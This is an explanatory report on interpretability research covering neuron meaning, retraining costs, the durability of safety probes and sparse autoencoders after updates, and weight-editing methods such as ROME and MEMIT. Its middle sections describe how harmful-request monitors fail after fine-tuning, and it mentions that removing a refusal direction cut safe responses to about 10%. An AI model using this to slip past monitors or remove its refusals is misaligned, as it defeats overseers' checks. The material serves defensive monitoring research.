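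The objection is that "one job" can be defined loosely enough to cover almost anything. The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which also explains why it responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, and why round shapes inhibit it. That is a testable improvement on "cats and cars". His example of a language neuron is less convincing. It began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains how the three came together, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could fairly say that it responds to a letter pattern and a phrase. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

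*NeuronScope* (2026) shows that the number of functions found in a neuron depends heavily on how researchers count them. Its method breaks the texts that activate a neuron into small conditions and clusters these by similarity. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the method found about five clusters per neuron. One neuron had separate clusters for causation and for the use of prepositions. Another researcher might count those as one function, since a phrase such as "because of" involves both.

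How interpretable a network appears depends on the tools as much as on the definition. In 2023 the OpenAI project could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to the same network with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. *I Can See Everything* notes that the two percentages are not directly comparable because the criteria also changed, but the network was the same. A tool that failed on more than 98% of neurons is a poor guide to whether neurons get less clear with size, which weakens the evidence for the downward trend that Bills and colleagues found. The figures of 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B do not show that clarity rises with size either, because one counts neurons and the other counts poles, and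 the two models differ in design and training data as well as size.

#### Testing the descriptions

A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour is better evidence than one that only sounds reasonable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in the MoE model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a given neuron. In a harder test, they used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and put the simulated values into the model. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that any simulation could repair. They found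 that most neurons have either one role or one that far outweighs the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to contribute unrelated concepts at different times. It is still the more useful measure for tracing a single answer, which only requires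 knowing what the neuron is doing in that answer.

None of this rules out interference between features in large models. *Signal in the Noise* looked for seemingly unrelated concepts that interfere with each other inside two small models. Changes based on patterns the two models shared also shifted the predictions of much larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some interference therefore remains at 70 billion parameters, and it is not random. Cammarata might say that these concepts are related in ways nobody had noticed.

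### Training a model for clarity

Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that developers would have to train for interpretability explicitly, and one company has since tried it at several sizes. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) starts with pretraining data that the company has annotated with more than 33,000 concepts. A "concept module" sits between the body of the transformer and the output matrix, and rewrites the final vector as a sum:

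h = k + u + ε

Here k is the part built from the labelled concepts, u is the part built from further concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the output matrix is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. Training rewards the whole model for predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts, reconstructing the vector, and keeping k and u from duplicating each other.

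Guide Labs trained two families of these models, one that writes text in order and one that uses a form of diffusion, over a thousand-fold range of computation. It measured how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts, how separate k and u are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well each concept's effect on the output matches its human label. All four improved with computation. The company fitted each measure m to

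m(C) = e ± A C^(−β)

where C is the training computation, e is the value that the measure approaches as C grows, and β sets how quickly it gets there. It then separated the number of parameters P from the number of training tokens D:

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^(−α) + A_D D^(−β))

The R² of a fit is the share of the variation between models that it accounts for. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 when the formula used computation alone, and from 0.62 to 0.94 when it used parameters and tokens separately. The second formula has five fitted numbers instead of three, which makes a closer fit easier to get, so a better test is how well the laws predict the results of a larger model. The laws fitted to small models closely predicted the results of the company's 8-billion-parameter model on three of the measures, but that model did better than predicted on the separation of k and u.

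Adding parameters helped most with detecting the concepts and keeping k and u separate. More data mainly brought the concepts' effects on the output closer to their human labels. Guide Labs suggests that a wider model has more room for its concepts. This fits the n/d formula, because the library stays at about 33,000 concepts as the model widens, so there are fewer labelled concepts per dimension. An ordinary language model has no fixed library and may learn new features as fast as it gains dimensions.

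These results therefore don't show that GPT-style models become easier to interpret as they grow. The training also rewards detection and separation, and quantities that training rewards usually improve with more computation. Guide Labs sells models built this way and designed the measures itself. It has shown that larger models don't have to be harder to interpret if developers train for interpretability.

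### The amount to examine

A feed-forward layer has three matrices, so each neuron takes up 3d parameters in a model of width d. The number of neurons is therefore roughly the number of feed-forward parameters divided by 3d. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons in each of its 6,144 experts, or 4.7 million in all, about 15 times as many as GPT-2 XL. If Kimi K3 has a width of about 8,000, it has more than 100 million neurons. The public site Neuronpedia added neurons in November 2026, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* puts the collection at 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

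Arora, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, and they built a circuit-tracing method that uses neurons (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). If this holds for the largest models, labelling their neurons will still be a huge job, but nobody will first have to train an SAE larger than the model.

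To explain a single answer, researchers need only the neurons that matter for it. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons for each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, set the rest to zero, and saw the model's prediction loss rise by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the exercise on 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In the dense families, the results were:

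| Family | Smallest and largest model | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number of neurons needed still rises in every family, but more slowly than the parameter count. A full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model involves 286,000 neurons, far more than anyone could read. inneratom-ai points out that the 7.8% figure leaves out a shared expert that runs for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule.

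### The share of behaviour explained

There is much less evidence on how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain, and none of it comes from applying one method to models ranging from small to the largest. Anthropic's circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody has published the same measurement for models of different sizes. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

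A small rise in loss can also mean a large drop in ability. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training computation, so a model with 2.9% higher loss performs like one trained with a little over half the computation. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed may therefore carry abilities that took nearly half the training computation to acquire. The problem is worse in larger models, because each doubling of computation reduces loss only slightly, and a small unexplained remainder can contain whatever the larger model does better than the smaller one.

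Average loss on ordinary text is even less informative about unusual inputs, where dangerous behaviour is most likely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the neuron results to be repeated on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on some safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

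Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that neurons that are easy to interpret individually can be hard to interpret in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 47 billion pairs of neurons to check, and a network with 100 million neurons has five million billion.

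## What does it cost to retrain a very large model?

People use "retraining" for three jobs whose prices can differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

Pretraining a model again from scratch discards the old parameters and starts from random ones. The developer needs the whole training corpus, usually trillions of tokens, and a large cluster of chips for weeks or months.

Continued pretraining resumes next-token training of an existing model on new data, so it requires the model's weights. It also requires mixing in text that resembles the original corpus to limit catastrophic forgetting. Outsiders rarely have that text. DeepSeek, for example, published V3's weights but not its training data.

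To repeat post-training, a developer starts from a saved copy of the pretrained model. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but the worked examples and scoring procedures it needs are harder to produce. Anyone with enough hardware can post-train an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model can do only what the developer's fine-tuning service allows. A developer who changes the pretrained model normally has to repeat post-training too.

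### Counting the operations

Nearly all the computation in training is matrix multiplication. For each token, every parameter in use multiplies one number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and on its parameters. Each of those two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, which adds four operations. The total is

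C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For an MoE model, N is the number of active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026). The formula leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens, which matter more as texts get longer.

Training figures are public for two models from 2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Llama 3.1*. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It has two-thirds more parameters than the Llama model but took less than a tenth of the computation to train.

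The amount of training data matters as much as the model's size. Training Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations by *UberWeb*'s estimate, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-8B has 84 times fewer total parameters, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

### From operations to dollars

To convert operations into chip-hours, divide by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, according to NVIDIA. Real runs achieve only part of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of the peak and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At 35% and $2, the results are:

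| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Estimated chip-hours | 30.4 million | 2.6 million |
| Developer's reported chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Estimated cost | $61 million | $5.3 million |
| Cost of the reported hours | $62 million | $5.6 million |

The match depends partly on the assumed utilisation of 35%. Assuming 20% would have given 53 million hours and $106 million for Llama. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format that the chips can process about twice as fast, so it used a smaller share of the available speed.

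The public figures for Kimi K3 are less complete, but the formula gives a rough estimate. If Moonshot AI trained the model's 104 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3, the run took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations and would cost roughly $36 million on the same assumptions. That is less than for Llama 3.1 405B, although Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters in total.

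The smaller jobs are much cheaper. Continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B on 100 billion tokens would cost about $390,000, and fine-tuning it on a billion tokens about $3,900. For DeepSeek-V3, the same jobs would cost about $36,000 and $360. Reinforcement learning costs more per token than these jobs because the model has to generate its own answers first, and chips run at lower utilisation while generating text.

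Even a short update needs a lot of hardware at once. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* requires at least 576 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 46 terabytes in total, to run its version of the training workload. The weights take up only 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each, but training also has to store the gradients, running averages for each parameter, and activations for the backward pass. On 576 chips, the 100-billion-token update would take two weeks and the full pretraining run about six years. MoE designs reduce the number of operations but not this memory. Techniques that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory.

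### The cost of the largest runs

Frontier developers rarely publish their training costs, so most estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Costs grow more slowly because chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023.

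The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It would cost about $800 million at 35% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A chart of Epoch's database in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the most expensive run up to July 2026 costing hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars. These figures are compatible because the database doesn't use rental prices, but spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life and adds energy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that rental prices give estimates about twice as high on average.

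Cottier and colleagues also estimated in 2024 that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The current growth rate is higher, at a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, costs would have risen more than fortyfold in the three years since GPT-4 in 2023, but Poleg's chart shows only a tenfold rise. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so the most expensive runs may be missing.

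Whether a few hundred million dollars is too expensive depends on who is paying. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that figure includes the cost of serving users.

### The research behind the final run

The costs above cover only the final training run. DeepSeek cautioned that its $5.6 million covered only the official training of V3, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*. Before that run, a developer also pays for experiments with smaller models, synthetic data, and models it never releases.

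Denain and Wu estimated the size of this hidden part for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and final runs accounted for 9.6% of that. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The estimates have wide error bars.

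If the same ratios held for one new model, its total compute bill would be between 4 and 10 times the cost of its final run. This estimate applies to a developer that wants a better model and does not yet know how to build one. It is an upper estimate because some of the research will also serve later models. A developer that only wants to repeat a known recipe on corrected data, for instance to remove a copyrighted collection, pays little more than the cost of the final run because it has already paid for the research. Both cases exclude staff costs, which Cottier and colleagues estimated at 29 to 49% of development cost for four models, including GPT-4.

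### How long a run can last

Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has also grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

The reason is that waiting has value. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that chips and training methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years has to start with the chips and methods available L years before the deadline, so the effective computation it achieves is proportional to

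L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result threefold. That makes g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own calculation gives the same median, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers who want more computation will have to use more chips at once.

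At the same rates, matching a year-old model from scratch costs only about a quarter of what the original did. Frontier costs still rise because developers keep training bigger models on more data. But a training run that takes several months is too slow to be a practical way to correct a newly found error, whatever the budget.

### Safety evaluations after an update

An update also makes earlier tests less informative, because they were run on weights that are no longer in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a government institute tests a frozen copy of a model and its findings hold until the developer releases the next version. The essay is mostly about future models that would learn continuously from their users. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant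 that gradually refuses less because it learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason. The original test of its refusals then no longer applies, even though nobody attacked the model.

The essay argues this point without measuring it, and accepts that frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale. But ordinary updates carry some of the same risk. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) notes. A developer therefore can't assume that a narrow update left safety behaviour unchanged, and has to rerun at least the main tests.

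The essay proposes a quicker check. If researchers knew which 50 features implement refusal, they could inspect those features after every update instead of trying an enormous number of prompts. This would require the tools that read the features to still work after each update.

### Do probes still work?

Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

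Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model, and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the pretrained models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A 30° rotation alone would leave 87% of the separation between the two groups. The probes kept 88 to 98% on the reasoning models, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the directions the probes use.

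*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much worse results with smaller updates. Duan trained probes for four properties on two models and tested 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. When the weights were stored at lower precision, at most 3.3% of probes lost 0.05 or more of AUC, but after fine-tuning, 43 to 54% did, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, 13.75% also fell below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

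The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Duan's average combines properties with very different results. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, and some of the updates had directly retrained how the model handles such information. Probes trained on XSTest, the prompt collection Tsatsos also used, had a large drop in only 8%. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan tested six fixed layers. A probe for harmful requests at a well-chosen layer seems fairly durable, but this is weak evidence that probes for other properties are.

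Duan found that the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. An easier repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same text through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and put that matrix in front of the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered as little as half the loss or brought the AUC above 0.70.

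A monitor can become unreliable after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. AUC measures only whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones, but a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Shire and Kim set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public updates, some of which they tested on two datasets. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No update changed the AUC by more than 0.0058 at the layers they had selected for the probes. An update can also make the monitor miss more harmful prompts. When Mistral replaced version 0.1 of its 7-billion-parameter chat model with version 0.2, the monitor's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%.

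This fault is easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold, which brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases of their first set. The developer only has to know that the threshold needs resetting, but checking AUC alone would not reveal this.

### Do sparse autoencoders still work?

Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, so reusing one saves far more computation than reusing a probe. Developers already reuse SAEs. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features that was trained once on the pretrained GPT-4o and then applied to several post-trained versions.

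In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on six pairs of pretrained and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Dictionaries from the pretrained models were 7 to 8% worse at reconstructing the chat models' activations on conversations than the pretrained models' activations on ordinary text. Most of that loss came from the switch to conversations, and the change of model added only 2 to 3%. Tsatsos cites a similar test on Mistral-7B, where an old dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance and a new one preserved 99.01%. The same approach failed on an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during fine-tuning.

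A dictionary that still reconstructs activations well after fine-tuning can be kept, but its labels need checking after each update. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two models' activations differed most. Of all the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10 to 50% were active in both. They then listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the pretrained version of Gemma-2-2B, and the 64 that did so in the chat version. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut its share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, so those features did control refusal. Anyone who had identified the refusal features before fine-tuning and monitored them afterwards would have been watching mostly the wrong ones.

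Larger changes can ruin the dictionary too. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that the old dictionary of a model that links images to text effectively collapsed when the model was fine-tuned. Even with a penalty that kept the new activations close to the old ones, feature overlap was only 0.67. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found that a dictionary reconstructed a Gemma model's activations less accurately after repeated rounds of training, especially in deeper layers, but tests of individual features gave mixed results. Training the dictionary further repaired much of the damage in the middle layer.

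Pretraining from scratch disrupts these tools more than the changes above, because the new model starts from different random values and need not use the same directions. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who detected hidden triggers using directions that carried over between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model but not between different pretrained models. Researchers can still save some of the work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* fitted a simple map between a small model and a larger one, and used it to convert the small model's SAE into a starting point for the larger model's. Training the larger model's SAE then took up to 50% less compute.

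## Can a single fact be changed by editing the weights?

If a model names the wrong president of a country, a developer can edit the model instead of retraining it, by calculating a small change to one or a few of its weight matrices. The edit usually makes the model complete a sentence about the president with the new name. Researchers disagree about how often the edit still works in ordinary use, and about whether the model has learned a fact or just a link between two words.

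### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Most editing methods start from a view of where a model keeps its facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares a feed-forward layer to a memory with one entry per neuron. The neuron's input weights are a key kᵢ, and its output vector is a value vᵢ. The layer computes

output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector and f is the threshold function. The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream. On this view, a key matches some pattern in the text, and its value favours the tokens that tend to come next.

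ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on which many later editors build, uses a coarser version of this idea. It treats the whole list of neuron activations as one key k and the layer's whole output as one value v, so the layer's last matrix W turns keys into values (v = Wk). A fact then depends on how W responds to one direction, not on any particular neuron. An editor can change one key's value without affecting another's if the two keys are at right angles, but if they overlap, changing one value tends to shift the other.

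### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Suppose they want a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

The researchers first use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation. They then run it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that activation matters. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that position, feed-forward layers accounted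 for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, so ROME edits a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network.

The key is the list of neuron activations in that layer at the last token of "Space Needle". ROME averages it over 50 short, random pieces of opening text so that the key depends less on what comes before the name.

To find the new value, ROME keeps all the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust only the layer's output at that token until the model predicts "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the edit does not also change how the model describes the building.

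Finally, ROME calculates the change to W that maps the key exactly to the new value while disturbing other keys as little as possible. In GPT-2 XL, this change alters nearly all of the 10.2 million entries of one matrix, about 0.7% of the model. The change is the product of two vectors that together contain only 8,000 numbers.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they built for the purpose. In GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and only 40.4% after plain fine-tuning of one layer.

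The effect is clearer in text written by the edited models. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL still described his fellow physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit, but it credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. That claim did not follow from the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models guess in this way.

### One equation for many edits

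ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first calculates the vector that layer 8 should output. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on through layer 8.

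In each layer, MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the quantity to minimise as

L(Δ) = λ₁ ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂ ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix and Δ is the change to it. The columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, and those of K₀ and V₀ are the old ones. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the edits and the old facts count. Since W₀ already maps K₀ to V₀, the second term is just λ₂ ‖ΔK₀‖², the disturbance to the old keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

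Δ = λ₁ R K₁ᵀ (λ₁ K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂ K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − W₀K₁

R is the difference between the values the editor wants and the values the layer currently produces. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ measures how strongly the old keys point in each direction. Nobody can list every fact stored in a model, so editors estimate this matrix from sample text, often 100,000 facts from Wikipedia.

MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in a single batch, using real facts from a question-answering collection called zsRE. The edited model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. On the original prompts, the rate was 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits and 69.6% after simple fine-tuning.

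### A worked edit

A layer with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the balance. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let both coefficients be 1. Let K₀K₀ᵀ be diag(4, 1), so that the old keys use the first direction more heavily than the second. The editor wants to change the output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 2).

The gap R is (0, 1). The matrix to invert is ((1, 1), (1, 1)) + ((4, 0), (0, 1)) = ((5, 1), (1, 2)), and its inverse is ((2, −1), (−1, 5)) divided by 9. Multiplying the key by this inverse gives (1/9, 4/9), so the update is

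Δ = ((0, 0), (1/9, 4/9))

The second output for the key (1, 1) rises from 1 to 1 + 5/9, or about 1.56. It falls short of 2 because the objective also penalises disturbing the old keys. The weights change four times as much along the rarely used direction as along the common one, because a change of the same size disturbs the old keys less there.

Raising the coefficient λ₁ makes the edit more complete and the side effects larger:

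| λ₁ | Second output for the key (1, 1) | Shift for an old key (1, 0) | Shift for an old key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Without limit | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A larger coefficient scales up the whole update, including the side effects, so the ratio between the two shifts never changes. The last row is ROME's solution, which requires the edit to be exact.

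At the opposite extreme, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to preserving the old facts. It allows changes only in directions that the old keys hardly use, defined as those where K₀K₀ᵀ has an eigenvalue below 0.01. In the example above, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so AlphaEdit could change nothing. If the second eigenvalue were 0.001, AlphaEdit would raise the output to 1.5 without changing the output for the key (1, 0). Real layers have thousands of input directions, and the method depends on the old keys hardly using some of them.

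Fang and colleagues prove that such an update preserves the old facts, but the proof covers only the sampled keys and treats small eigenvalues as zero. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in successive batches. The model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of the edited CounterFact prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On prompts about similar subjects that should not have changed, the share for which the old answer was more probable fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Editing in rarely used directions may also be risky. Ren, Song and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) that a change of a given size distorts a model's internal vectors most in directions where they normally vary least.

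### Other kinds of editor

Some researchers train a second network to do the editing. The best-known example is MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). It computes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the new fact, then uses small learned networks to turn that gradient into a more targeted change. The gradient of a weight matrix for one input is the product of two vectors, so these networks can work with the vectors instead of the matrix. For a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, they handle 18,432 numbers instead of 59 million. They are trained to produce edits that carry over to paraphrases and don't change the answers to unrelated prompts. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND learns to edit one particular set of weights and gets worse as successive edits move the model away from them.

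Other editing methods leave the original weights alone and add new ones. WISE trains a side network on the new facts and uses a routing rule to send each query to either that network or the original layer. Unrelated queries should then get their old answers. This requires storing extra parameters, and the router can mistakenly send a paraphrase of an edited question to the original layer.

Memory-based editing methods store new facts outside the network and look them up when a question arrives. In SERAC, a small classifier checks whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a separate small model answers using the edit; otherwise, the original model answers. A simpler version retrieves the stored text and adds it to the prompt.

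### Four tests of an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by reliability, generalization, locality and portability. Suppose an editor changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, an example that Meng and colleagues use for MEMIT:

| Test | Prompt | Answer after a good edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | baseball |
| Generalization | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | baseball |
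| Locality | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | basketball, as before |
| Portability | "What does Michael Jordan hit the ball with?" | a bat |

Ren and colleagues define three of these as the share of test prompts on which the model's most probable answer is correct. They define locality as the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct.

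A locality score depends heavily on which unrelated prompts researchers choose. An edit that makes the model call every basketball player a baseball player would fail a question about Kobe Bryant's sport but pass one about the age of a London clock tower. Meng and colleagues noticed this problem with zsRE, which checks locality on randomly chosen facts, and built CounterFact partly to fix it.

### Does an edit work where the fact was?

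ROME's success looked like evidence that causal tracing had found where GPT stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They traced each fact and used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

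They found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME edited them successfully at layer 6. It achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last.

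Hase and colleagues then changed the task to resemble tracing more closely. In the closest match, they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation. The result also held for other editing methods, for zsRE, and for GPT-2 XL.

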